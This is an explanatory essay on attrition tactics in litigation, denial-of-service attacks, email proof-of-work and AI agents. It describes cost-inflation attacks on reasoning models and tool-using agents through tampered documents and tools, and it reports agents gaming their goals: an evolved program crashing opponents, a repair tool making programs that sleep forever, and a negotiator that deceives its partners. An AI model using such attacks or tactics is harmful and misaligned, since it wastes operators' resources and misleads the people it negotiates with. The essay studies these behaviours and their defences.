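Courts can reduce some disputes over evidence without taking evidence away from anyone. In a pilot project for employment cases, federal judges required both sides to exchange a standard set of information early on. The Federal Judicial Center (2016) found that lawyers filed discovery motions, which ask a judge to settle a dispute over evidence, in 12% of the pilot cases and 21% of comparison cases. The Center's later report, *Initial Discovery Protocols for Employment Cases*, again found fewer of these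 motions, but the pilot cases did not end any sooner.

### Suits meant to silence critics

A plaintiff may also use the cost of a lawsuit to silence someone. A strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, targets people who speak out on public issues, usually by suing them for defamation. In 2006 Donald Trump, then a property developer, sued the journalist Tim O'Brien over a book about him, and lost. *Silencing Pollution* (Chen, Ke and Kuang, 2026) quotes his later explanation: "I did it to make his life miserable, which I'm happy about".

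Schaufele (2022), in *Chilling Effects from Anti-SLAPP Laws*, points out that a SLAPP differs from an ordinary nuisance suit because the plaintiff gains something outside the case. Suppose a developer expects to make $10 million from a building project that a residents' group opposes. A $50,000 lawsuit that distracts the group and raises the chance of approval by one percentage point is worth $100,000 to the developer, even if it is certain to fail in court. This plaintiff would not be satisfied with a settlement equal to the cost of the defence.

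The Institute for Free Speech (2025), which campaigns for laws against SLAPPs, estimates that the median cost of defeating a typical meritless defamation suit is $39,000. *The Empirical Reality of Contemporary Libel Litigation* reports a survey by the MLRC, a media lawyers' association, of libel complaints that major news companies had received since 2009. The companies reported 246 cases and won 75% of 177 motions that could have ended a case before trial. This shows that many libel suits fail, but the survey covers large companies that can afford to fight. It would not include bloggers who delete an article after one threatening letter.

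Court records from Ontario suggest that defendants often call suits SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation) too freely. Schaufele counted 52 motions to dismiss alleged SLAPPs between 2016 and 2021. Developers had brought only five of the suits, and judges dismissed all five. Judges dismissed only 15 of the other 47, most of which were defamation disputes between individuals. They let the remaining 32 continue, and a law that dismissed every suit a defendant called a SLAPP would have blocked those too.

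### When filing fees do the work

In mass arbitration, individuals use arbitration fees to put pressure on a company. Many companies' contracts require customers or workers to bring disputes to a private arbitrator one at a time, with the company paying most of the fees. This usually protects the company, because few people will pursue a $200 claim alone. But a law firm can sign up thousands of people with similar claims and file all the claims at once.

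In 2020, a federal judge in California ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with 5,010 couriers. The filing fees, at about $1,900 each, came to roughly $9.5 million before an arbitrator had considered any claim. The savings that Rosenberg and Shavell describe for a defendant with many similar suits don't help here, because the company owes a separate fee for each claim.

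A company facing mass arbitration fees may pay to settle claims it would have defeated, so mass arbitration can be an attrition tactic under the working test. However, the company wrote the contract that prevented the claimants from suing as a group, and the fees may be the only thing that makes it take valid small claims seriously. Settlements are usually confidential, so it is hard to tell how much of the money reflects the strength of the claims.

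In 2024, the American Arbitration Association, which handles many of these cases, introduced a flat fee for opening a mass filing and postponed most fees for individual cases. This reduces the early pressure on companies to settle and doesn't prevent anyone from filing.

### Making the loser pay

*The Social versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit* (Shavell, 1981) attributes some excessive litigation to people considering their own legal costs but not the defendant's when they decide whether to sue. Under the usual American rule, each side pays its own lawyers, whereas the British rule makes the loser pay for both sides.

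In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, the British rule eliminates nuisance suits. If the defendant spends $200 on a defence, the plaintiff withdraws and the defendant gets the $200 back, so the defendant has no reason to pay a $180 demand. But Rosenberg and Shavell warn against treating this result as a recommendation, because the rule also affects every other kind of case.

Suppose a plaintiff has an even chance of winning $250, and a trial would cost the plaintiff $100 and the defendant $200. Under the American rule, each side pays its own costs, so the plaintiff expects to gain $25, which is $125 from the judgment minus $100 in costs. Under the British rule, the loser pays both sides' costs, so the plaintiff has an even chance of owing $300, or $150 on average, and expects to lose $25. With these costs, the British rule makes a trial more attractive only to plaintiffs with more than a two-thirds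 chance of winning. A person who can't risk a $300 bill might give up a case with even better odds.

Bebchuk and Chang (1996), in *An Analysis of Fee Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*, show that when plaintiffs are unsure of the outcome, they don't make the right decisions about suing either when each side pays its own legal fees or when the loser pays both sides' fees. They also examine rules that consider how decisively one side won, which could make plaintiffs pay the defendant's fees after hopeless suits but not after narrow defeats.

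From 1980 to 1985, Florida made the losing side in medical malpractice cases pay the winner's legal fees. The economists James Hughes and Edward Snyder found that plaintiffs dropped more of their claims under this rule, while those who continued won more often at trial and received larger settlements. This suggests that the rule mainly discouraged weak claims, though some people with good cases may have dropped them because they could not afford to lose.

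Another proposal would let defendants choose in advance to make settlements unenforceable, so that a plaintiff who only wanted a settlement would have no reason to sue. Sichelman replies in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits* that this would block legitimate claims too. For example, the plaintiff with a 70% chance of winning $300 would get nothing.

### Punishing baseless and repeated filings

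Federal courts can also penalise lawyers and parties for baseless filings. According to Rosenberg and Shavell, judges were reluctant to do this because a plaintiff can almost always find some arguable basis for a suit. A 1983 amendment made penalties mandatory, but lawyers then began fighting over the penalties themselves. In 1993, rule-makers made them optional again and gave parties 21 days to withdraw a challenged filing. These penalties do little against a party that wears down its opponent with filings that are each barely defensible.

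Courts can also look at a person's whole record. In California, a judge can declare someone a vexatious litigant if they have lost at least five cases in seven years while representing themselves. The judge can then require them to get permission before filing another case without a lawyer. This limits the burden on future defendants and still leaves a way to bring a valid claim. But it comes too late for earlier defendants, and it doesn't cover a company that always uses lawyers, however many weak cases the company brings.

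Since 2015, federal rules have required discovery to be proportionate to the needs of the case, including the amount at stake. This is meant to stop a party from demanding $50,000 worth of searching in a $20,000 dispute, but a judge has to estimate how useful the evidence will be before anyone has seen it.

### Laws against SLAPPs

Anti-SLAPP laws make a baseless suit expensive for the plaintiff before it becomes very expensive for the defendant. Chen and colleagues explain that the American laws typically let a defendant ask for early dismissal and generally pause discovery until the judge decides. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff pays the defendant's legal fees.

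More than 30 US states had such laws by 2019. Some cover only statements made to government bodies, while others protect any speech on matters of public interest. Fifteen states had adopted versions of the same model law by October 2025, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

The number of SLAPPs these laws prevent is hard to measure, so researchers have looked for other effects. Chen and colleagues compared firms in states that adopted the laws at different times, using 118,287 annual records from 1990 to 2019. Toxic emissions fell after the laws passed, but economic activity did not. The researchers attribute this to critics becoming freer to expose polluters, which is plausible, but the study did not measure lawsuits.

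Schaufele found a less welcome effect in Canada, where anti-SLAPP laws reduced average construction investment in a city by between $60 million and $80 million a month. Builders also started 120 fewer single-family homes a month, partly offset by more apartments. These figures are consistent both with developers losing an unfair way to silence opponents and with local opponents becoming better able to block useful housing.

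Anti-SLAPP motions to dismiss a lawsuit are often expensive for defendants when they fail. Macnab (2024) makes this point in *Anti-SLAPP motions often an expensive endeavour when unsuccessful*, which describes a report on every such motion heard in Canada in 2023.

The European Union's 2024 directive against SLAPPs requires national laws to allow early dismissal of manifestly unfounded claims, provide financial protections such as cost recovery and penalties, and protect defendants against judgments from courts outside the EU. It applies only to civil cases with a cross-border element. *Italy's anti-SLAPP law* (Giufrè, 2026) cites a campaign coalition's count that only 8.5% of European SLAPPs are cross-border.

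Member states had until 7 May 2026 to put the directive into national law. By then, only seven of the 26 countries it binds had final legislation: Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden (van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026, *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline*). In July, the European Commission opened proceedings against 14 countries, including Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, for failing to report complete measures (EAPIL, 2026, *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition*).

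By October, Italy had passed a law implementing the EU's anti-SLAPP directive, but it covers only cross-border civil cases and, according to Giufrè, defines "cross-border" more narrowly than the directive does. France's rules also apply to domestic cases, but they disappointed free-speech advocates, according to Granchet's *Transposition de la directive anti-SLAPP en droit français* (2026). Spain still had no law in early November, according to El Plural's *La Directiva Europea anti-SLAPP que España no ha llegado a transponer* (2026).

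Austria had only a draft law at the end of November. It covers domestic cases but limits the penalty for an abusive suit to three times the value of the claim, down from 100 times in an earlier version. *Austria* (Komarova, 2026) presents a letter from seven press-freedom groups asking the government to consider the defendant's losses and the claimant's wealth instead. Under the draft, a wealthy claimant who sued a journalist for €5,000 would risk a penalty of at most €15,000, which could be much less than the suit cost the journalist.

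## What denial-of-service attacks show about cheap requests and costly replies

In a denial-of-service attack, someone sends a computer more work than it can handle, and it slows down or stops answering its real users. The requests do harm only because answering them takes work, so this is the simplest form of attrition by overload. A court can order an abusive litigant to pay, but a website's operators often can't identify their attackers, so they have to change how much work each side has to do instead.

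Cloudflare (2026), which shields websites from denial-of-service attacks, blocked 18.2 million attacks on networks between July and September 2026. About 96% ended in under ten minutes, and about 98% used less than a gigabit per second, which is still enough to overwhelm a server.

### Amplification

Suppose a request costs $0.01 to send and $2 to answer. Each dollar an attacker spends can then cost the defender $200, so an attacker who spends $50 can impose costs of $10,000.

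Network engineers use a similar ratio called the amplification factor, but they usually count bytes instead of dollars. *UDP-Based Amplification Attacks*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, divides the bytes in a server's reply by the bytes in the request. The factor is 28 to 54 for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and 557 for a system that synchronises clocks. For Memcached, which stores data for quick retrieval, it is 10,000 to 51,000.

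These replies go to the victim rather than the attacker, because the attacker forges the victim's address on the request, like someone ordering catalogues in a neighbour's name. With an amplification factor of 50, an attacker sending 20 megabits per second can direct one gigabit per second at the victim.

The damage also depends on the victim's capacity. A gigabit of traffic per second can take down a small website, but it is only 1/500,000 of the capacity of Cloudflare's network.

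### Changing the costs

A rate limit caps how many requests one sender can make in a given period. In the example above, a limit of ten requests a day would cap the cost of answering each sender at $20 a day. But an attacker with a thousand addresses could still make ten thousand requests a day, and a limit on the number of requests doesn't help much if some cost far more to answer than others.

Rate limits therefore work better when a sender can't easily pretend to be someone else. Network operators can discard traffic whose return address doesn't belong to the network it came from. If all the major carriers did this, attacks that rely on forged addresses would end immediately, according to Cloudflare's *Memcached DDoS attack*. Attacks from hijacked computers would continue because their addresses are real.

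Another defence is to do a cheap check before any expensive work. If a $0.02 check catches 95% of hostile requests, the average cost of handling one falls from $2 to $0.02 + 0.05 × $2 = $0.12, and the cost ratio falls from 200 to 12. Attackers also can't use a server to amplify traffic if its replies are never larger than the requests. Early dismissal of a lawsuit works in a similar way, but asking a judge for it can be expensive.

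The recipient can also require the sender to do more work. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed that senders solve a moderately hard problem before each message instead of paying a fee. In a later version called hashcash, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address and the time with different numbers, and runs each combination through a scrambling function until the result starts with enough zeros. Each extra binary zero doubles the average number of attempts, so 20 zeros take about a million. The recipient can check the answer with a single calculation.

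### Why no single price worked for email

Using proof-of-work to stop spam requires deciding how much computation each email should require. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated the amount from spammers' earnings.

1. A computer for sending spam cost about $1 a day to buy, power and connect, and they assumed a spammer would want another $1 a day in profit from it.
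2. Spammers had once charged advertisers as much as 0.1 cents per email, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return. At that price, a machine earns $2 by sending 2,000 emails.
3. A day has 86,400 seconds. To hold a machine to 2,000 emails a day, each one must take 86,400 / 2,000 = 43 seconds of computation.

A limit of 2,000 emails a day is well above the 60 or so legitimate emails that the average computer sent, not counting mailing lists. The margin is smaller for people with slow computers, because spammers would buy fast ones and the limit has to hold for those. Even with puzzles designed to narrow the gap, a fast machine could be four times as quick as a slow one, so a slow computer could send only about 500 emails a day, or eight times the average.

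Spammers could also avoid buying machines by hijacking other people's. If they controlled a million, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 emails a day. Each email would then take 346 seconds, and the limit would be only about four times the daily average.

Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The fair comparison was by the hour, because a hijacked machine can work on puzzles all day, whereas many people switched on their computers shortly before sending email. On that basis, the scheme would have hindered between 5% and 13% of honest senders, depending on which limit applied. A single puzzle difficulty for everyone would work only if abusers sent many orders of magnitude more email than honest people do.

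Later proposals varied the amount of work required of different senders. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed requiring proof of work only for messages that a filter suspected were spam. This spares most honest senders, but it depends on the filter, and anyone it wrongly suspects has to do the work. jl.ly's *Another try at proof-of-work e-postage* (2006), a blog post about a similar effort to rescue the idea, points out that proof of work fails on an internet full of hijacked machines. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Will Proof-of-Work Die a Green Death?* (2009), a blogger reported never having seen a full refutation of Laurie and Clayton's paper, nearly five years after it appeared.

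*Security Without Detection* (2025) returns to the idea of imposing costs on attackers, this time to protect small connected devices. In its cost model, an attacker spends about 29,000 times as much as the defender, and more than 100 times as much even under the least favourable assumptions. These ratios compare the attacker with the defender, so they don't address Laurie and Clayton's objection about honest senders, who face the same puzzle as the attacker.

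A flat fee for messages would have a similar problem in the kettle dispute. If each side paid $1 per message, six rounds would cost the firm $6.30 instead of $0.30, still far less than the $80 it keeps. The customer, who already faced $90 worth of effort, would pay another $6.

### When a language model has to reply

Developers who build applications on a language model usually pay by the token, a short piece of text. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and the developer pays for those tokens too, even if the user never sees them. Many users pay a flat subscription or nothing, so they don't pay more when the model does extra reasoning.

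*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) tested how much more a model reasons when someone has tampered with a document it consults to answer a question. Across nine models, reasoning rose by up to 46 times on one set of questions, 13 times on another and 12 times on a third. Accuracy usually changed little, so a user reading the answers would have had little reason to suspect anything.

These ratios depend heavily on how much reasoning a question normally needs. Under attack, OpenAI's o1 model used between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens on every type of question. That was 46 times the usual number for questions that normally needed about 160 tokens, but only 6 times for those that normally needed 1,300. These figures compare the victim's token use with its own normal use rather than with the resources the attacker uses, so they aren't cost ratios in the sense of the kettle example.

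Newer models were no more resistant. Under attack, GPT-5 used about 3,600 reasoning tokens, compared with about 2,200 for the older o3-mini. Each GPT-5 token also cost more than twice as much, so one manipulated question cost about 4 cents on GPT-5 and about 1 cent on o3-mini. These amounts are small, but a single altered web page could affect every user whose question leads a model to it.

*ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that hostile questions made models generate 287 times as many tokens as the questions contained, but only 6 to 7 times as many as ordinary questions did. The questions came from a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which earned more reward when its questions were predicted to cause more reasoning. This is a clear case of an agent rewarded for making another system do more work. It shows that training can improve the tactic, but not that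 an agent rewarded only for winning would discover it.

In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, hostile requests made up 10% of traffic but took 64% of computing time, and roughly halved the rate at which the system served everyone else. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that long replies harmed other users much less. Even when 50% to 75% of requests were hostile, other users waited only about 3% to 5.7% longer for a reply to begin. Modern servers start a new request whenever an earlier one finishes, so a long reply takes up one slot without blocking the others.

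That protection depends on the server having enough memory. When Wang and colleagues targeted memory instead, the wait before a reply began grew by as much as 742 times. In *ThinkTrap* (2025), a small test server ran out of memory after about 80 hostile requests, which arrived at only ten a minute, too slowly for an ordinary rate limit to have stopped them.

### Agents that pay again for every step

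Agents can run up larger bills because they work in many steps and often use outside tools, such as a document search. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a controlled simulator to measure what happened when an attacker controlled the tool. In the worst case, average output per task rose 658-fold, from 87 tokens to 57,255, and the smallest increase was 65-fold. The agents still completed their tasks nearly as often as before, so checking only the final result would have missed the attack.

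An agent may also pay for the same text repeatedly, because it rereads earlier tool results each time it calls the model. If the initial instructions contain P tokens and each tool result adds T, then N calls process a total of

N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T tokens.

With P = 1,000 and T = 500, ten calls process 32,500 tokens and twenty process 115,000, about 3.5 times as many.

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 243 sessions. One session processed 14,293 times as many input tokens in total as its first call did. Among sessions with a listed price, the most expensive attack cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive ordinary session. But over the same four steps, the most direct attack cost only 25% to 31% more than ordinary work. The very large ratios therefore seem to come mainly from keeping the agent going, which makes this kind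 of attack closer to exhaustion than to a sudden flood.

There is little evidence about such attacks outside the laboratory. *Clawdrain* (2026) notes this gap for attacks that arrive through add-on instructions. Zhang and colleagues report that token use rose by 6 to 7 times in the paper's own test in a realistic setting.

Limiting an agent's spending is a better defence than limiting its number of requests. Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks against a set of checks that run before each new call to the model, including one on total spending, and the checks stopped all 41. Deleting old tool results also saves money, but agents then succeeded at only 2 of 12 tasks that required them to remember earlier results. When short summaries replaced the old results, agents succeeded at 10 or 11, depending on the model provider. Few developers seem to use such protections. In a random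 sample of 95 public software projects that connect agents to tools, only 17 had any of them and just one limited cost.

### Traps for crawlers

Website owners can also waste an attacker's resources by sending replies that take little computing power to produce. AI companies use programs called crawlers to collect web pages for training, and some ignore instructions to stay away. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) announced a tool that leads such crawlers into a maze of linked pages. Cloudflare fills these pages in advance with factual text unrelated to the site, so serving them takes little computing power, while the crawler uses time and computing power on useless material.

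Website owners choose whether to turn the tool on, and human visitors don't see the links. Cloudflare still offered the tool in August 2026, according to its documentation page, *AI Labyrinth*.

The maze is only partly attrition under the working test. If crawling took no resources, the maze would waste nothing, but it would still help Cloudflare identify bots, since a person is very unlikely to follow four of these links in a row. A crawler can also avoid the wasted effort by obeying the site's instructions, whereas the kettle customer can avoid it only by giving up a valid claim.

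*Let Them Steal* (2026) applies a similar idea to people who try to copy a language model by asking it large numbers of questions. The defender builds a trap once, while the number of questions the copier wastes grows with the copier's budget, so the more the copier spends, the more it wastes relative to the defender's effort.

### Disruption and concessions

People who launch denial-of-service attacks often want only disruption, and such attacks succeed if the target's website goes down. Cloudflare (2026) reported that researchers recorded 149 claims of attacks by political hackers on 110 organisations in the 72 hours after Israel and the United States struck Iran in February 2026.

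A plaintiff or negotiator usually wants the other side to agree to something, and an office that has stopped functioning can't approve a settlement. The pressure therefore has to make the other side want to concede while leaving it able to do so. A party that already has the money, like the firm in the kettle dispute, doesn't have this limit.

Litigants also have to identify themselves, and a judge can penalise them. They can't forge an address or hijack a million computers, so a litigant who wants to wear down an opponent has to use moves that the rules allow, which are harder to filter out. A server can drop a suspicious request without giving a reason, and an honest user can usually try again, but an overloaded court or complaints office that discarded filings this way would reject some valid claims.

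An AI agent in training may face none of these constraints unless its designers build them in. If a game awards victory to whichever player is still running, an agent can win just by disrupting its opponents, as a program did in 1997 when its opponents crashed.

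## Agents that learned to stall, repeat and crash opponents

In 1997, students in a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row, a larger version of noughts and crosses, on a board with no edges. Most searched through possible moves, but one was a neural network produced by artificial evolution, which makes random changes to many networks and copies the more successful ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the network won many of its games by crashing its opponents.

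The evolved network chose each move by giving coordinates, which its designer had encoded in a way that allowed very large numbers. The other programs enlarged their stored copy of the board whenever a piece landed outside it. A piece a million rows and a million columns away would require a complete grid of a trillion squares, or about a terabyte of memory at one byte per square. The network opened with a far-away move, and its opponents ran out of memory and forfeited.

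By the working test, the whole gain came from attrition. A piece that far away is useless for making five in a row, so the move would have wasted a turn against an opponent with unlimited memory. Nobody had told the network to crash its opponents, and it got no reward for using up their memory beyond the win itself. The tactic depended on the other programs storing the whole grid. A program that stored only the occupied squares would have kept playing.

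The story takes up one paragraph in a collection of 32 anecdotes, which Lehman and colleagues picked from 90 submissions because they were surprising. It shows that selecting agents for winning can produce an overload tactic, but not how often this happens.

Another of the anecdotes involves stalling without an opponent. Users of GenProg, an evolutionary program that repaired faulty software, limited how much computing time each candidate repair could use. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses no computing time. Limiting one resource can leave another uncontrolled, in this case elapsed time. Similarly, a cap on the number of messages an agent may send would not stop it from taking a week over each.

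### Repeating a demand until the partner agrees

Unlike the 1997 program, a negotiating agent has to persuade the other side to agree. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the earliest experiments in training a program to negotiate in ordinary English.

In a negotiation game used by researchers at Facebook, two parties divided a handful of books, hats and balls. Each item had a different value to each party, neither could see the other's values, and all the items together were worth 10 points to each. If they failed to agree, both got zero. The researchers first trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then had a copy of it negotiate against the original, rewarding the copy for the points it won. They kept the original fixed because when both networks changed, their language stopped resembling English.

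The reward did not penalize longer conversations, and a deal was worth the same number of points whenever it came. The training formula did contain a discount factor of 0.95, but it only affected how credit for the result was divided among the words in a conversation, with later words getting more.

Before each message, some versions of the agent also generated ten possible replies, simulated five continuations of each and sent the reply with the best average score. They ran the simulations with the agent's own model of how conversations go, so the scores depended on that model's predictions of what the other side would do.

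| Agent | Agreement with simulated partner | Agreement with people | Average score with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 87.9% | 76.5% | 4.7 |
| Trained on reward | 89.9% | 67.3% | 4.3 |
| Imitation with look-ahead | 92.9% | 72.1% | 5.2 |
| Trained on reward, with look-ahead | 94.4% | 57.2% | 4.6 |

The agent with both reward training and look-ahead had longer conversations with people, averaging 7.2 turns compared with 5.3 for the imitation-only agent. It tended to repeat the same demand in different words. This worked well on the simulated partner, but people often walked away with nothing rather than give in. Lewis and colleagues don't give the average length for an agent with reward training alone, so it is unclear how much training and look-ahead each contributed to the difference.

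When this agent reached a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 points, against 6.2 for the imitation-only agent. But it failed to reach one so often that its overall average was slightly lower. Its human partners also did worse, averaging 4.2 points, down from 5.8.

The partner's training helps explain why repetition worked on it. It had learned to predict what a person would say next, and about 80% of the negotiations it learned from had ended in agreement. Lewis and colleagues also point out that such a model tends to accept an offer rather than make a new one, because there are fewer ways to word an acceptance. Each repetition was therefore another chance for the partner to accept. If that chance were 30% each time, four repetitions would succeed 76% of the time. People remember their earlier refusals, and some resent being asked again.

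An agent learns what works on its training partner. This one learned to be stubborn because its partner didn't punish stubbornness, and it then lost deals with people who did. Conversely, an agent trained on a tireless partner could seem harmless but still have a lot to gain from stalling when it deals with tired customers.

The simulated partner lost nothing by replying, so the repeated demands were not attrition against it. It is less clear whether they were attrition against people. The workers who supplied the original negotiations earned 15 cents for each one, plus 5 cents for a top score, so a longer conversation lowered their hourly pay. If the people who tested the agent worked on similar terms, some may have agreed just to finish. But the agent never practised against people, so it can't have learned the tactic from their impatience.

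The completed deals also show little sign that the stubborn agent wore its partners down. It scored 1.8 points more per deal than the imitation-only agent, while its partners scored only 0.5 points less, partly because its deals wasted fewer points. But the people it would have pushed into the worst deals may be among those who left without one.

The agent also had an irritating habit of opening a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer, perhaps because those words usually come near the end of a successful negotiation. It used deception, rather than attrition, when it pretended to want items that were worth nothing to it so that it could later give them up as a concession.

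### Threats that went nowhere

In the board game Stratego, each player has 40 pieces, hides their ranks from the opponent and tries to capture the opponent's flag. DeepMind's program DeepNash learned the game entirely by playing against itself. It won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, a website where many of the strongest players compete, and reached third place in its rankings (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*).

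DeepNash often moved a piece back and forth between two squares to threaten a weaker piece, which had to retreat each time. The rules allow this up to a point, but human opponents found it annoying, and the game's international federation could in some cases treat it as unsporting. It also sometimes led to draws in games DeepNash could have won.

Perolat and colleagues made two changes to how the finished program played:

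- They restricted pointless threats. DeepNash could threaten a piece by moving back and forth three times, as the rules allow. After that, it could make only one more such threat with the same piece against the same target in the same small area. If the target retreated, DeepNash had to do something else unless it had no alternative.
- They made the program more "eager" by distorting its sense of time. Games ended in a draw after 200 moves without an attack, and DeepNash could see what fraction r of that limit had passed. The researchers replaced r with 1 − (1 − r)². After 100 quiet moves, the true fraction was 0.5 but the program saw 0.75, as if 150 moves had gone by.

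Both changes applied only after training, so DeepNash never learned to drop the habit. The restriction on threats did not apply to its opponents.

The habit probably comes more from indifference to time than from any attempt to wear opponents down. DeepNash trained against itself, and a copy of a program doesn't get bored or annoyed by repeated threats. A win after 900 moves was also worth as much as a win after 300, so it had little reason to hurry until a draw was close. Each threat took DeepNash one move to make and the opponent one move to answer, a cost ratio of about 1. Perolat and colleagues report that DeepNash missed some wins because of the repetition, and they don't describe any games that it won because a person lost patience. On this evidence, the habit fails the working test for attrition, though a human opponent might experience it as attrition.

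DeepNash was itself vulnerable to being worn down. It chose its moves partly at random, which is sensible in a game with hidden pieces, but this left a small chance of a terrible move on every turn. An opponent who knew this could avoid fights, make harmless moves and wait. If the chance of a disastrous mistake were 0.1% per move, the chance of at least one would be about 10% over 100 moves and 63% over 1,000. The opponent could win this way without improving their own position, because DeepNash had to keep replying. This is attrition by exhaustion if the risk of error counts as a cost of replying.

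The researchers dealt with this partly during training and partly afterwards, by removing moves the program had less than a 3% chance of playing and rounding the remaining probabilities. An automated negotiator could have a similar weakness. If it has a small chance of making a foolish concession in each message, a customer who keeps writing will eventually get one.

### A buyer that learned to hold out

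Language models let researchers train negotiators on a much wider range of conversations. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (April 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to haggle as the buyer over products sold on Amazon. The seller was a copy of the same model without this training. Neither side knew the other's limit, and the researchers' software blocked any sale below the seller's cost.

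If the two sides agreed, the buyer's reward was

reward = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|

In one example, the product was a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer had a budget of $56, and the seller's cost was $23.24. Before training, the buyer opened at $50, then offered $56 and said this was its maximum. The seller accepted, so the buyer's reward was 0. After training, the buyer opened at $10, moved to $25, then offered $30 and said it could go no higher. The seller accepted again, and the buyer's reward was 26 / 32.76, or about 0.79.

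The buyer got 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget or broke the format rules. In some negotiations the seller's cost was higher than the buyer's budget, so the buyer could do no better than 0. Its instructions were to get the lowest price it could "in limited turns", with no mention of stalling.

Training compared eight attempts at each product, using the same kind of group average as *DeepSeek-R1*. Liu and colleagues describe four phases:

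1. In the first 12 rounds of training, the buyer learned to open far below its budget, and its reward rose.
2. From round 12 to round 20, its opening offers were so low that sellers often walked away. The share of successful deals fell to its lowest point, conversations reached their greatest length, and the reward stopped rising.
3. From round 20 to round 30, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly and deals recovered.
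4. From round 30 to round 60, its opening offers fell again, but this time about 90% of possible deals still went through. Conversations became longer again.

On products it hadn't seen before, the trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.77, while GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, earned 0.40. Both reached deals about 92% of the time.

The second phase turned out differently from the 2017 experiment because the seller was willing to leave. The buyer earned nothing when it held out for too much, so it learned to moderate its demands. Lewis and colleagues' agent had no such incentive because its partner nearly always agreed.

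Liu and colleagues attribute the longer conversations in the fourth phase, which might look like stalling, to better persuasion, with the buyer gradually talking the seller down. But some of the extra length may come from negotiations in which no deal was possible and the buyer had nothing to win. Their separate figures show that where a deal was possible, conversations were longest around round 20 and then settled at a lower length. They stayed longer where no deal was possible, as the buyer kept looking for an acceptable price before giving up. In the cologne example, the trained buyer needed only three messages, one more than before training.

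Longer conversations wouldn't be evidence of attrition here anyway, because extra turns were no burden to either side. The seller didn't lose money, get tired or have other customers waiting. Since it could already answer for free, the buyer's gains count under the working test as ordinary hard bargaining, helped by some bluffing. The buyer that said it could go no higher than $30, for example, had another $26 to spend.

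The six-round limit is a possible exception. Both sides knew about it, and in the cologne negotiation before training, the seller privately reasoned that running out of turns was one reason to accept. A buyer could exploit this by refusing every offer until the last round. That would be closer to using a deadline than to exhausting the seller, since the buyer also gets nothing if the rounds run out. Researchers could test whether the limit accounts for part of the trained buyer's advantage by raising it from six rounds to sixty and checking whether the advantage shrinks.

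The buyer's willingness to risk a deal was clearer against a stronger seller. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer reached a deal 75% of the time, compared with 91% for a GPT-5.4 buyer, but its reward was more than twice as high (0.41 against 0.18). The reward encourages risking deals this way because a buyer that captures 80% of the available money in half its negotiations earns the same average as one that captures 40% every time, and the seller's losses from failed deals don't affect the reward.

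Persistence helped most when the seller was stubborn. In one test, the researchers instructed the seller to refuse almost every offer. The trained buyer still closed 40% of deals, while GPT-5.4 closed fewer than 7%.

### One seller, several buyers

In July 2026, several of the same researchers reversed the roles and trained a seller. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the seller dealt with three buyers at once, each in a private conversation. The buyers were copies of the buyer from the April study, so they were already trained to haggle. The seller could send each buyer up to three messages, but only seven in total, so it had to decide how to divide them.

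The selling agent's reward was the fraction of the gap between its cost and the list price that it captured, capped at 1. It got 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it sold below cost or broke the rules.

Through training, the seller learned to repeat the list price. It was selling a stroller bag that cost it $18.75 and was listed at $34.99, and it told three buyers, one after another, that it couldn't go lower. Two stopped raising their offers. The third, which had the largest budget, raised its offer from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted for a reward of about 0.85. Before training, the model had spoken to only one buyer and sold the bag for $19.00, for a reward of about 0.015.

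On the standard test, the trained seller closed 82.8% of deals, more than any comparison model. But it closed only 70.7% against five buyers with more varied habits and budgets, while GPT-5.1 with high reasoning closed 95.1%. The trained seller still earned a higher reward, 0.54 to GPT-5.1's 0.40. As in the April study, it gave up some deals to get better terms on the rest.

The repetition resembles what the 2017 agent did, but here every message to one buyer left the seller fewer for the others, while the buyers lost nothing by waiting or replying. Repeating the price was a way to find out who could pay more. The seller would have learned just as much from the buyers' replies if answering had been even easier for them, so this isn't attrition either. Conversation length isn't among the five measures Liu and colleagues track, so the study can't show whether training made the seller drag conversations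 out.

### The experiment nobody has run

Only the 1997 memory crash is clearly an attrition tactic that a program found while being selected for winning. It worked by overloading other programs. None of the experiments with trained negotiators shows that an agent rewarded only for results learns to win by delay or exhaustion.

These experiments don't rule out attrition either, because they gave it almost no opportunity. DeepNash played against an equal, and the simulated partners in the negotiation studies had nothing to lose by continuing. The bargaining models predict that attrition will work when the other side loses more by waiting, and none of these experiments trained an agent under that condition.

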